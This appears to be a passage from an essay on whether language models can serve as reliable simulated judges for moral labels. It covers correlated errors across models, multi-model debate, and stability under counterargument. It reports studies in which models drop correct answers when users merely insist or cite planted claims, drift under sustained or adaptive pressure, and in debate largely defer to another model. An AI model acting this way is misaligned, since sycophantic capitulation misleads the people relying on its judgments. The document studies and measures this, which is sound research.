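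When models make the same mistakes, a vote among them doesn't help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions such a panel contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, and found an average correlation of 0.391 between two models' errors. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effective votes, where k is the number of judges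 and φ the average correlation:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

By the same formula, the twelve raters in the agreement test would count as 2.3 independent votes, and adding more judges could never raise that above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, but independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

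The obvious remedy is to use models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it on 15 open models. They were interested in *false agreement*, which occurs when two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

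The first term is the overlap expected by chance if the two models were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4% + 5.8% = 9.8% of them. Cutting the correlation to 0.26 lowers the total only to 8.2%, because the first term doesn't change.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in practice. They used probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Using a more accurate model prevented more shared mistakes than using a less closely related one.

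All of these measurements need an answer key, so nobody can repeat them for contested moral questions. Judges' moral errors might be less alike than their errors about law or logic, but a developer who relies on this is assuming that the errors are independent, which the agreement test requires and cannot check.

### How far models agree on moral questions

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) found an early sign that models' moral agreement might come from similar training. Its survey, *MoralChoice*, gave 28 models 687 easy moral scenarios and 680 ambiguous ones. Most models chose the commonsense action in the easy cases and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. But GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2 had clear and similar preferences even in the ambiguous cases, with a correlation of at least 0.75 between any two of them. For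 example, all four strongly favored refusing to help a terminally ill mother end her life. None of the four had a correlation above 0.28 with any model in a second group, mostly open models tuned on academic tasks. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that the four agreed because their commercial developers had tuned them on human preferences. If they were right, the four models' agreement about assisted suicide should count as closer to one opinion than to four independent ones.

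Other models of that period agreed much less. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave seven of them 10,826 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The models could blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. Even GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from the same company, had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.31.

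Some of this disagreement reflects how hard the dilemmas were, since the models tended to agree more where Redditors agreed more. But the models also tended toward different verdicts. Llama 2 blamed the poster in 79% of cases, while Mistral mostly blamed both sides or neither. Random variation can't explain all of the disagreement. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen compared each model's repeated answers with one another, GPT-4 scored 0.85 and Claude Haiku 0.89. Several of the models were small and are long out of date.

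More recent models agree more, although the studies used different questions. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 short moral questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. The three models had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.815, compared with 0.755 for the human annotators. The models also gave similar reasons. When models and annotators judged an everyday act wrong, they picked the principles it violated from a list of ten, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. On average, two models' choices overlapped by 69%, two people's by 42%, and a model's and a person's by 35%.

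The overlap in reasons could mean that the models identify the morally relevant features of a case more clearly than people do, but near-copies would be expected to show the same overlap. On Goldman's account, a second model that reaches the same verdict for the same reasons provides no evidence that it reached the verdict independently.

High average agreement can also hide disagreement on the questions that matter. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put 100 scenarios to five frontier models and found an alpha of 0.78. All five agreed on 79 scenarios, but on the other 21 alpha was 0.08, about what chance would produce. That low figure partly reflects selection, because Madur chose those 21 scenarios for the models' disagreement on them. When even one of five models dissents, at most six of the ten possible pairs can agree.

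When Madur let the models reason before answering, the average number of agreeing pairs on the disputed scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7. Some increase was likely anyway, since scenarios selected for disagreement tend to produce less of it when retested. An overall agreement figure of 0.78 is weak evidence of agreement on assisted suicide if most of the questions were easy, so a developer should have people identify the contested questions in advance and score those separately.

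Each of these studies gave all its models the same instructions, so the results show how much verdicts depend on the choice of model, but not how much they depend on whether the imagined judge is an impartial observer or a reflective person.

### Agreement after discussion

A consensus panel adds discussion, which could make agreement more or less valuable. A model given another's argument may detect a mistake, which is Goldman's second route to a useful opinion, or it may simply switch to the other model's answer.

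Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2026), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss 1,000 Reddit dilemmas that had especially divided commenters. In one format, two models gave their verdicts at the same time. If they disagreed, they read each other's explanations and answered again, for up to four rounds. Their instructions were to find the correct verdict and not to change their answers merely to reach consensus.

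Discussion greatly increased agreement. GPT and Claude gave the same verdict on 66% of the dilemmas before seeing each other's answers, and on 91% by the end. For GPT and Gemini, agreement rose from 54% to 83%. But Claude and Gemini made nearly all the changes. GPT changed its first verdict in 3% of its debates with Claude, while Claude changed its own in 28%. In the 1,000 debates between GPT and Gemini, GPT changed its verdict in 0.6% and Gemini in 41%.

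GPT's behavior in a second format makes it hard to believe that it won so often because its verdicts were better. In that format, the models answered in turn, and the second saw the first's verdict before giving its own. GPT agreed immediately in nearly 90% of cases when Claude went first, while Claude agreed immediately in only about 40% when GPT went first. GPT had hardly ever given way in the other format, although the dilemmas and the available arguments were the same. After adjusting for the dilemma and for each model's usual verdicts, Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated that one earlier vote for a verdict in the same round multiplied GPT's odds of choosing it by 9.2 and Claude's by 1.03, which is practically no effect.

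In debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, the models' explanations also became more alike, with the overlap between the values they cited rising by 30–60%. This could reflect persuasion, but a model could also have given in on the verdict and then adopted the other's reasons.

These models are old, and newer ones may handle discussion better. Even so, a developer who wants to use agreement as evidence should count only the verdicts recorded before the raters saw one another's answers. For a simulated panel, the developer should also change who speaks first. If the verdict then changes, the speaking order helped decide it.

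### Would ideal judges agree with one another?

Perfect simulations of ideal judges would agree only if the ideal judges did. Firth's theory depends on that agreement. It holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if and only if every ideal observer would disapprove of it. If one ideal observer would disapprove of buying factory-farmed meat and another would approve, neither verdict is true.

Richard Brandt objected that Firth's conditions do not rule out such a split, because two fully informed, impartial and calm observers could still react differently if they grew up differently. During his fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona, he learned that children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and that adults saw little wrong in it. Brandt looked for a factual belief that might explain why he reacted differently, such as a belief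 that birds feel no pain, but found none. If he was right, more information would not have resolved his disagreement with the Hopi. Michele Moody-Adams later questioned whether an outsider can be confident that two cultures understand an act in the same way. If they don't, a hidden disagreement about the facts may remain.

Michael Smith was more optimistic about agreement. In *The Moral Problem* (1994) he argued that people have a reason to do something only if all fully rational people would want it done in those circumstances, so moral reasons exist only if fully rational people would converge. Smith thought the history of moral argument gave some grounds for expecting convergence, since questions such as slavery once divided thoughtful people and no longer do. He suggested that many of the remaining disputes persist because one side defers to authority instead of reflecting freely.

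Goldman's proof is a reason for caution about this evidence. People who came to agree about slavery read the same books, lived under the same laws and imitated their neighbors, so they did not reach their views independently. Their agreement supports Smith only to the extent that people were more likely to accept good arguments than bad ones.

Even one person's reflection may not have a single endpoint. Suppose two copies of the same woman each reflect for a thousand years, and eventually read the same books and live through the same experiences, but in a different order. One starts by nursing dying relatives and the other by studying economics. Each interprets what comes later in light of what she already cares about, so they may end up with different values even though neither has missed a fact or reasoned badly. "A person after a thousand years of reflection" could therefore describe many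 different judges. A language model asked to simulate that person will simulate one of them, and its training will influence which.

The developer also has to choose the idealizations. On the evidential reading, the developer should choose those most likely to track the truth, but has no way to check which ones do. On the constitutive reading, there is no independent truth to guide the choice. The developer could go by what people currently admire in a judge, but people differ on this, and some would change their minds if they thought about it longer. Asking an ideal judge to choose is circular, because the developer must first choose that judge. Most judges would probably also approve of their own specification. A judge without attachments would regard them as a source of bias, for example, and one who valued loyalty would think a judge without it lacked something.

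In practice, the developer decides how to specify the ideal judges. A developer who writes all the specifications will tend to write judges that share the developer's outlook, so the judges can easily pass the agreement test by accident. A better method is to have people with opposed moral views each describe the judge they would trust, and to use all the descriptions.

The test can be useful even if ideal judges disagree on some questions. Judges that disagree about how much loyalty matters may all condemn torturing an animal for fun. If widely different idealizations support the same verdict, and the models demonstrably respond to the differences between them, the verdict doesn't depend on which idealization the developer picked. This agreement reduces the risk of having described the wrong judge, but it does less to reduce the risk that the model simulates every judge badly in the same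 way.

The dispute also affects how much agreement a developer should hope for. If ideal judges would disagree on some questions, good simulations of them should disagree too. When very different simulated judges agree on every contested question, the most likely explanation is that the model has given them all the same opinions.

### What disagreement shows

When a question has two possible verdicts and only one is right, any disagreement between two raters means one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30 of 100 such questions, they have made at least 30 mistakes between them, so at least one of them has an error rate of 15% or more. The developer can work this out without an answer key. Agreement on all 100 questions would put no limit on their error rates, because both raters could be right every time or wrong every time.

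The same reasoning applies to Madur's 21 disputed scenarios. If each scenario has a right answer, a four-to-one split means at least one of the five verdicts is wrong, and a three-to-two split means at least two are. The average number of agreeing pairs was 5.4, so about 15 of the scenarios must have split four to one and about six three to two. At least a quarter of the models' verdicts on these scenarios were therefore wrong. Nobody could derive such a minimum for the 79 scenarios on which the models agreed.

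Disagreement between near-copies is especially informative because it is unexpected. In the earlier example, when the first rater says yes, the near-copy disagrees with probability 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.15 if it is false. Disagreement is therefore three times as likely when the first rater is wrong, and the likelihood ratio for the two verdicts together is 2.67 × (0.05 / 0.15) = 0.89. Agreement raises the chance that the claim is true only from 73% to 75%, but disagreement lowers it to 47%. The near-copy disagrees in only about 8% of the cases in which the first rater says yes, so most of the test's value comes from a small number of questions.

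This works only if a rater dissents more often when the others are wrong. Llama 2 blamed so many Reddit posters that its disagreement with another model mostly reflected its own tendency to blame. Even then, on the constitutive reading, if two ideal judges would really react differently, both simulations may be accurate, and the mistake is to assume that the question has one answer.

A rater can also contradict itself. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both has made a mistake, which we can detect without knowing which claim is true. If two models both accept both claims, simply comparing their answers would show agreement and miss the shared mistake.

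The developer can ask a moral judge in separate conversations whether a purchase is wrong and whether it is permissible. This check misses errors where the judge accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent. In Gorbett and colleagues' illustration, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In six of those pairs they also accept the true claim, so the contradiction reveals the error. In the other four they reject the true claim, and the check can't distinguish their answers from correct ones.

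A developer can often find out why two judges disagree. Suppose the impartial observer condemns buying factory-farmed meat and the reflective person permits it. The developer can give both judges the same estimate of how one purchase affects the number of animals on farms and ask again. If they now agree, they had been assuming different facts, and the developer can check the estimate. If they still disagree, the developer can rewrite each description to say that animals count, or that they don't. If a verdict then changes, it depended on a choice the developer had made without noticing. If the judges disagree even after both changes, they probably differ over how much an animal's suffering weighs against a person's pleasure or traditions. Training a model on a single label of "wrong" or "permissible" would leave out that difference.

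## Stability under counterargument

A developer can also test a rater on its own by arguing with it. People judge one another's opinions this way. Someone who still holds a view after hearing the best objections usually has better grounds for it than someone who has never heard any, and someone who drops a view at the first sign of disapproval probably had little reason to hold it. The test is easier to run on a language model than on a person, because the developer can try each argument in a new conversation, where the model remembers nothing of the earlier ones.

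### Running the test

The developer asks a question in a new conversation and records the verdict. Suppose the verdict is that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong. The developer argues that it is permissible, perhaps because one shopper's choice has no effect on how many animals farms raise, and asks for the verdict again. The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the verdict changes. The developer then repeats the test in a new conversation with an argument for the original verdict, which should not reverse it. In two further conversations, the developer gives the rater both arguments, once in each order. If the verdict matches whichever argument came last both times, it depended on their order.

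Psychologists run a similar test on people. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants judged whether it was appropriate to sacrifice one person to save five, and then read a ChatGPT argument for the opposite answer. Everyone who gave the same answer read the same text, which was prepared in advance, gave logical objections from five perspectives and avoided emotional appeals. A developer should also prepare the arguments in advance, and match the two sides for length, tone and quality. Otherwise a rater may look firm only because the arguments against it were weak.

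### How often verdicts change by themselves

A model may change its verdict after a counterargument for reasons unrelated to the argument. Language models choose their words partly at random, so they sometimes give different verdicts when asked the same question twice. The rate at which verdicts change when the question is repeated without a counterargument is the *noise floor*. If a model changes 12% of its verdicts after a counterargument and 9% when asked again without one, the argument accounts for only about 3 percentage points.

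In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured both rates on 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit community "Am I the Asshole". They had one model rewrite each post in 11 ways that kept the same moral conflict, and asked four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5) who was at fault.

| Change to the post | Verdicts that changed |
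|---|---|
| None (noise floor) | 8.3% |
| Surface edits, such as a remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasive cues, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| A change of narrator or point of view | 24.3% |

Surface edits may have had a small effect that the comparison with the noise floor hides, because the two rates are calculated differently. The noise floor is the share of dilemmas on which three identical runs did not all agree, while the other rows compare a single run with the model's most common verdict. A model that departs from its usual verdict once in 20 runs will give three matching verdicts only 86% of the time, so its noise floor would be 14% by the first measure and 5% by the second. A developer should calculate both rates the same way.

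Retelling the posts in the third person had a large effect, flipping 27.3% of verdicts. Two human reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and found the core conflict intact in all of them, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a new point of view can subtly change how responsible someone seems.

Noise also differs between models, from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek, so the same flip rate after an argument could be a real response to the argument in one model and ordinary variation in another. Noise differs between questions too, and rewriting most often changed a model's verdict on the dilemmas where its verdict also varied when it was asked again.

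Changing the format of the request also had a large effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared three structured formats: verdict before explanation, explanation before verdict, and the same instructions moved to the system prompt, a message that developers place ahead of the user's. On average, two formats produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. GPT-4.1, the model whose verdicts changed least when it was asked again, changed 39% of its verdicts on unedited posts when the instructions moved. These percentages are not directly comparable with those in the table, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva balanced this sample across kinds of verdict, which gave it an unusually large share of unstable cases. But the effect is large enough that a developer should keep the format fixed while testing an argument, then repeat the whole test in another format.

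Four models designed to reason at length before answering were no more stable, changing 19.4% of their verdicts on the same sample. Their reasoning contained more rechecking on the dilemmas where verdicts were least stable, probably because those dilemmas were harder.

Irrelevant text can shift a verdict. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, added short stories about things like a foul smell or a pleasant picnic to moral questions. In clear-cut cases, unpleasant stories lowered one small model's probability of choosing the moral action by about 30 percentage points. But compared with neutral stories, they lowered it by at most 9 points in any model, so most of the drop came from adding any story at all. The counterargument test needs a similar control that replaces the argument with an irrelevant passage of the same length.

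### Distance, source and numbers

An argument has features that are not part of its content, such as who makes it and how many people agree with it. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested three of these features on eight models, using 78 moral dilemmas that ranged from trolley problems to everyday disputes. The models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly preferring one option) to 7 (strongly preferring the other). For example, a model might answer 5, leaning toward "acceptable", when asked about breaking a promise to prevent significant harm. Wang and Koch also estimated the probability the model gave to each of the seven answers, so they could detect when a model became less confident without changing its answer.

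The first test varied the distance between a model's earlier answer and the position it was asked to consider. Each model received a reminder of its answer and an argument for a position on the other side of the scale, between one and six points away. In six of the eight models, arguments for a position one or two points away moved the average answer 31–50% of the way there. When the position was at least four points away, the average answer moved only 7–24% of the way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never adopted such a distant position, though its confidence in its original answer fell. The two exceptions were DeepSeek-V3.2, which moved further toward distant positions, and Qwen-2.5, for which distance made little difference.

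To check whether distant positions had worse arguments, Wang and Koch had a model rate every argument without knowing its distance. Adjusting for these ratings, length and sentiment changed the distance effect by no more than 19%. But closing a smaller share of a larger gap can mean moving just as far. GPT-5.4-mini closed 43% of a two-point gap for near positions (0.86 points) and 24% of a four-point gap for distant ones (0.96 points). Distant arguments therefore moved this model about as much as near ones, though they left it further from the position argued for.

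The distance pattern did not appear on 17 factual questions that Wang and Koch put to four of the models. Three of the four showed no significant effect of distance, and Qwen-3.7-Max did not move at all. Wang and Koch conclude that the pattern is specific to moral judgment, but acknowledge that 17 questions are few. The pattern may instead be absent because they kept only questions that all four models already answered correctly with some confidence, which left little movement to measure. Intermediate positions also make less sense for a yes-or-no fact than for a dilemma.

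A rater is partly reasonable to discount positions far from its own, because a conclusion that conflicts with much of what it has reason to believe needs stronger support. But how far away a position is depends on where the rater happened to start. A rater that started with the ordinary opinions of a slaveholding society would have found abolition very distant.

Wang and Koch tested the effect of the source by planting an answer other than the model's original one and varying how the prompt presented it. The table shows the share of trials in which the model then gave the planted answer a higher probability than its original one.

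| Model | "Your previous answer" | The user's answer | Another AI's answer | "Consider" this position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% | 90% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% | 85% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% | 54% |

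No model followed the user's supposed answer more often than its own, so a tendency to agree with the user can't be the whole explanation. In a follow-up with four models, most of the effect of attributing an answer to the model came from the word "your". The models also held on to planted answers that they had never given. When Wang and Koch argued for the original answer, seven of the eight models still favored the planted one in 26–47% of the trials in which they had adopted it, and Qwen-2.5 did so in 86%.

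These results affect how a developer should word the test. A rater that can see its earlier verdict may keep it only because the prompt calls it "your" verdict, so some trials should leave the earlier verdict out. A request to "consider" an argument may also work as an instruction to accept it. The last column shows that the newer models resisted a false memory much better than they resisted that request.

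Wang and Koch tested how the number of opponents affects a model's confidence. Each model gave an answer, then read arguments from three other copies of itself assigned to support or oppose that answer. Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5 lost confidence steadily as opponents replaced supporters. The five more capable models held firm when two copies opposed their answer and one supported it. In that case, GPT-4o's probability for its first answer rose by 0.27, compared with 0.13 when all three copies supported it. When all three copies opposed the answer, the more capable models abandoned it in 41.5% of trials, compared with 91.5% for Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5.

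Wang and Koch interpret this as greater independence in more capable models, although only two of their seven models were in the less capable group. GPT-5.4 also fits that interpretation poorly, because the probability it gave its first answer fell by 0.38 against three opponents, slightly more than Phi-4's. By Goldman's reasoning about followers, three copies of one model with assigned opinions provide no evidence beyond their arguments, so the number of opponents should not have mattered.

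### Drift over long exchanges

A rater may keep its verdict after one objection but change it by the tenth. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, asked nine models to make judgments, such as whether a text was toxic or written by an AI, and then challenged them over ten turns. The models' noise floors were 2–9%. When the challenger repeated the same doubt, counterargument or appeal to expert authority, about 80% of verdicts survived, and nearly all the flips came in the first two turns. A false report that three independent reviewers disagreed flipped about 27% of verdicts immediately. The most effective challenger over all ten turns was another language model that adapted its arguments to the rater's replies. About 80% of verdicts survived its first message, but only about half survived all ten.

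Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest noise floor, at 2%, but changed 44% of its verdicts under sustained pressure, so a low noise floor did not guarantee resistance. The study used deliberately borderline cases, which raised some of these rates. On an ordinary sample from one of its safety datasets, the flip rate under scripted challenges was 5–13 percentage points lower, but the rate under the adaptive challenger was about the same. Initial disagreement among the nine models was the best predictor of which verdicts would flip, so a verdict that passes the agreement test is more likely to pass the stability test.

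Most of the tasks had answer keys. Between 56% and 63% of the flips under scripted challenges were away from the right answer, as were 70% of those under the adaptive challenger. *Jagged Judges* attributes this to sycophancy overpowering accurate reassessment. But if a judge was right about 60% of the time and flipped its answers at random, about 60% of its flips would also be away from the right answer. The scripted results may therefore show only that the challenges were uninformative.

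Moral opinions can drift as well. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models from different companies debate moral dilemmas and whether to answer potentially harmful requests. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9%. In a related experiment, they measured a model's actions by which software tool it chose for a task. Stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, but actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. A developer who only asks for the verdict again may therefore miss some of the drift.

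Models can change their positions without anyone arguing with them. Geng and colleagues found that Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions after reading long political texts. Removing the sentences most closely related to each question did not consistently reduce the shift, so the models were apparently responding more to the general tenor of the texts than to particular arguments.

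A model's position can drift away from the user's claim as well as toward it. In 26.6% of the 300 five-turn conversations in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), the model went from neutrality or refusal to agreeing with the user's claim. But across individual turns, moves from neutral to agreement were only slightly more common than moves from neutral to disagreement (76 versus 63).

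The description of the judge can also lose its effect over a long conversation. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) instructed models at the start of a conversation to show either strong or weak benevolence, and in both cases their answers drifted back toward neutral over 100 turns. The paper measured only one value this way, but a developer who describes an impartial observer once and then asks a hundred questions may end up with the model's ordinary opinions.

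*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) found much less movement. Across repeated conversations between simulated people, the values of only 1.9–6.4% of the characters drifted, depending on the model. But the study used each character's first two conversations as the baseline, and many characters with moderate values had already moved away from their assigned profiles. A rater can likewise hold a stable position that doesn't match its description.

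Long-run drift hardly matters if a rater gives each label in a new conversation, but it matters much more when the idealization calls for long reflection. A developer might simulate a thousand years of thought by having the model read, write and argue with itself for many pages. The model's final verdict may differ from its first because it found better reasons, or because that much text tends to change its verdicts regardless of content.

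### Why a stable rater may still be a bad one

A rater can easily pass a stability test by ignoring the counterarguments. A known-bad rater that calls every act wrong will never change its verdict, and neither will one that applies a single mistaken rule to every case. If the developer counts stability as a pass, these raters will pass at least as often as a reliable one. A pass is therefore no evidence that a judge is reliable rather than one of these raters, because the likelihood ratio is at most 1.

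A real model can gain some stability by sticking to one ethical framework. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) tried to change models' judgments by stressing the benefits of the opposite verdict. Models changed or modified their judgment in 40% of cases when their reasoning had kept to one framework, and in 80% when it had shifted between frameworks. A model that consistently followed a bad framework would have the same advantage. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) also found that developers can train a model to be consistent without improving its moral judgment.

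Flips are just as hard to interpret. Suppose the rater stops condemning factory-farmed meat after reading that one purchase has no effect on farms. It may have noticed that its verdict depended on a doubtful assumption about supply. It may also have missed the obvious reply, that farms do respond to total demand and each purchase has some chance of affecting an order. The same flip could be a correction or a new mistake. What matters is whether good arguments move the rater more often than bad ones:

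revision difference = P(revises | sound argument) − P(revises | unsound argument)

Both kinds of argument oppose the rater's current verdict. In this invented example, the developer uses equal numbers of each.

| Rater | Revises after sound arguments | Revises after unsound arguments | Overall flip rate | Revision difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogmatist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pushover | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
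| Discerning rater | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A developer who looked only at the overall flip rate would choose the dogmatist. The revision difference correctly gives the dogmatist and the pushover the same score, because neither distinguishes good arguments from bad. Random flips also affect it less, because they raise both rates by similar amounts. With 100 arguments of each kind, the discerning rater's score would have a margin of error of about 0.11.

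A perfect score of 1 is not the aim, because a good argument can still lose to better ones on the other side. But when the discerning rater does revise, that is evidence the argument was sound. It is seven times as likely to revise after a sound argument as after an unsound one. If both kinds are equally common, seven of every eight of its revisions follow a sound argument, compared with half of the pushover's.

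Real models resemble the two extremes too closely. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models factual questions together with a claim that contradicted their answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the claim 21% of the time when it came from the user without support, and 27% of the time when it came from a source described as reliable. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. The reliable source raised the rate by 6 percentage points for Opus and 20 for Sonnet, so Sonnet changes its answer far more often but is also somewhat better at telling weak support from strong. The user's claim had about as much effect when Shapira and colleagues told the models that only a private grader would see their answers, so pleasing the user is not the main cause of these changes.

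*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the revision difference. It reports how often models gave up correct answers when a user merely insisted on a wrong one, and how often they corrected wrong answers after reading relevant evidence. Llama 3.1 8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones, a difference of −0.10. Qwen3 8B gave up 17.1% and corrected 53.7%, a difference of 0.37. The two rates come from different questions, so subtracting them only approximates the revision difference, but a negative score is a clear warning. Training these models to resist pressure often made them less responsive to evidence too.

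### Who decides which arguments are sound?

Ma and colleagues could tell good revisions from bad ones because their questions had correct answers. On moral questions, someone first has to sort the arguments into sound and unsound, which brings back the problem of having no answer key. A sound argument has true premises and a conclusion that follows from them, so its conclusion is always true. Anyone who certifies as sound an argument that buying factory-farmed meat is permissible has therefore already decided that it is permissible. The revision difference would then partly measure how far the rater agrees with the developer, which was McGrath's objection to scoring moral verdicts.

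A looser standard helps a little. Shapira and colleagues judge a revision by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. A doctor can be right to change a diagnosis after a test result that later proves faulty, and an argument can justify a rater's revision without settling the question. But people who disagree about factory farming will often also disagree about which arguments meet this standard.

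The developer can partly avoid the problem by planting errors that people on both sides would recognize. One argument might have a logical error: "If the animals had been stolen, buying the meat would be wrong. They were not stolen, so buying it is not wrong." Another might rely on an obviously false claim, such as that chickens have no nervous system. People can see that these arguments fail without knowing whether buying the meat is wrong.

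A counterargument should also succeed when it corrects a factual error on which the verdict depends. Suppose the rater condemns a purchase only because the chickens lived in cages, and the developer then points out that the product was grown from cells, without any chickens. The rater's reason no longer applies, however much a chicken's suffering matters. If the rater keeps both its verdict and its reason, it has ignored the correction.

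Each flawed argument should resemble the good ones in length, confidence and supposed source. Otherwise, the rater could score well by recognizing a careless style. The developer should also plant errors in arguments for both conclusions. If the rater catches a false statistic in a defense of meat-eating but misses one in an attack on it, its existing opinion is determining which arguments it checks.

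*BASIL* (2025) also needs no answer key, because it compares a model's change of opinion with the change that Bayes' rule would require. For example, a rater might give a 60% chance that a purchase is wrong, or odds of 1.5. It then receives evidence that it rates half as likely if the purchase is wrong as if it is permissible. The odds should fall to 0.75, or a 43% chance. If the rater now gives 20%, it has moved too far by its own estimates. This check can expose a pushover, but a dogmatist can pass by treating every objection as worthless, because its mistaken estimates are consistent with its refusal to move.

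Testing a rater with planted errors has a similar limit. A rater that considers only slaveholders' interests could spot false statistics and invalid inferences, and score well while defending slavery. Its values are wrong, but the developer cannot plant an argument against them without first deciding which values are right. A high score is therefore evidence that the rater reasons carefully from its starting points, but much weaker evidence that those starting points are right. A low score is easier to interpret because, whatever the right moral view is, a rater that gives way to a faulty objection like "the animals were not stolen" as readily as to a genuine correction is not reasoning well enough to supply labels on disputed questions.

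### Order effects in philosophers

Human experts are not very stable either. In one pair of dilemmas, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people approve of diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person, but disapprove of pushing a man into its path to stop it. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* explains that people often judge at least one case in such a pair differently depending on which they see first.

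In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether training in philosophy prevents this. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. All participants rated two trolley cases in random order and chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One program would certainly save 200, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Some participants instead read the same programs described by how many people would die.

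The order of the cases and the choice between "saved" and "die" affected the philosophers' judgments at least as much as the other academics'. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to think of arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This did not reduce the effects. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues, or who said they had already held a stable opinion, were no less affected. Someone who reflected for much longer than 15 seconds, such as a person writing a book on the trolley problem, might do better, but the raters who label data for language models don't have years to reflect either.

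An order effect can result from reasonable thinking. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man in front of a trolley may notice that the next case is similar and reasonably judge it more cautiously. The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell cite order effects as evidence that people revise their moral opinions by comparing cases, but *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* disputes this interpretation. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's earlier study, from 2012, gives some reason to doubt it. Participants saw all the cases and then said whether they accepted general moral principles. The order of the cases still affected philosophers' answers about some principles, even though by then everyone had the same cases to compare. This evidence was tentative because the pattern differed between principles and between philosophers and other people.

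The same check can be easier to interpret with a simulated rater. The developer can show the rater both cases, ask for both verdicts again at the end, and compare these final verdicts between the two orders. The rater has the same information either way, so any difference beyond the noise floor comes from the order.

To count as reliable, a rater only has to be right more often than the people it would replace, so some instability does not disqualify it. Its responses should be compared with those people's responses to the same arguments, which *Jagged Judges* did not measure. The developer could give human raters both the good arguments and those with planted errors, then calculate their revision difference too. If they revised their judgments after 50% of the good arguments and 30% of the flawed ones, a simulated rater with rates of 40% and 10% would be better at telling the two apart,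 even though it revised its judgments less often.

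## Agreement with moral judgments that history later vindicated

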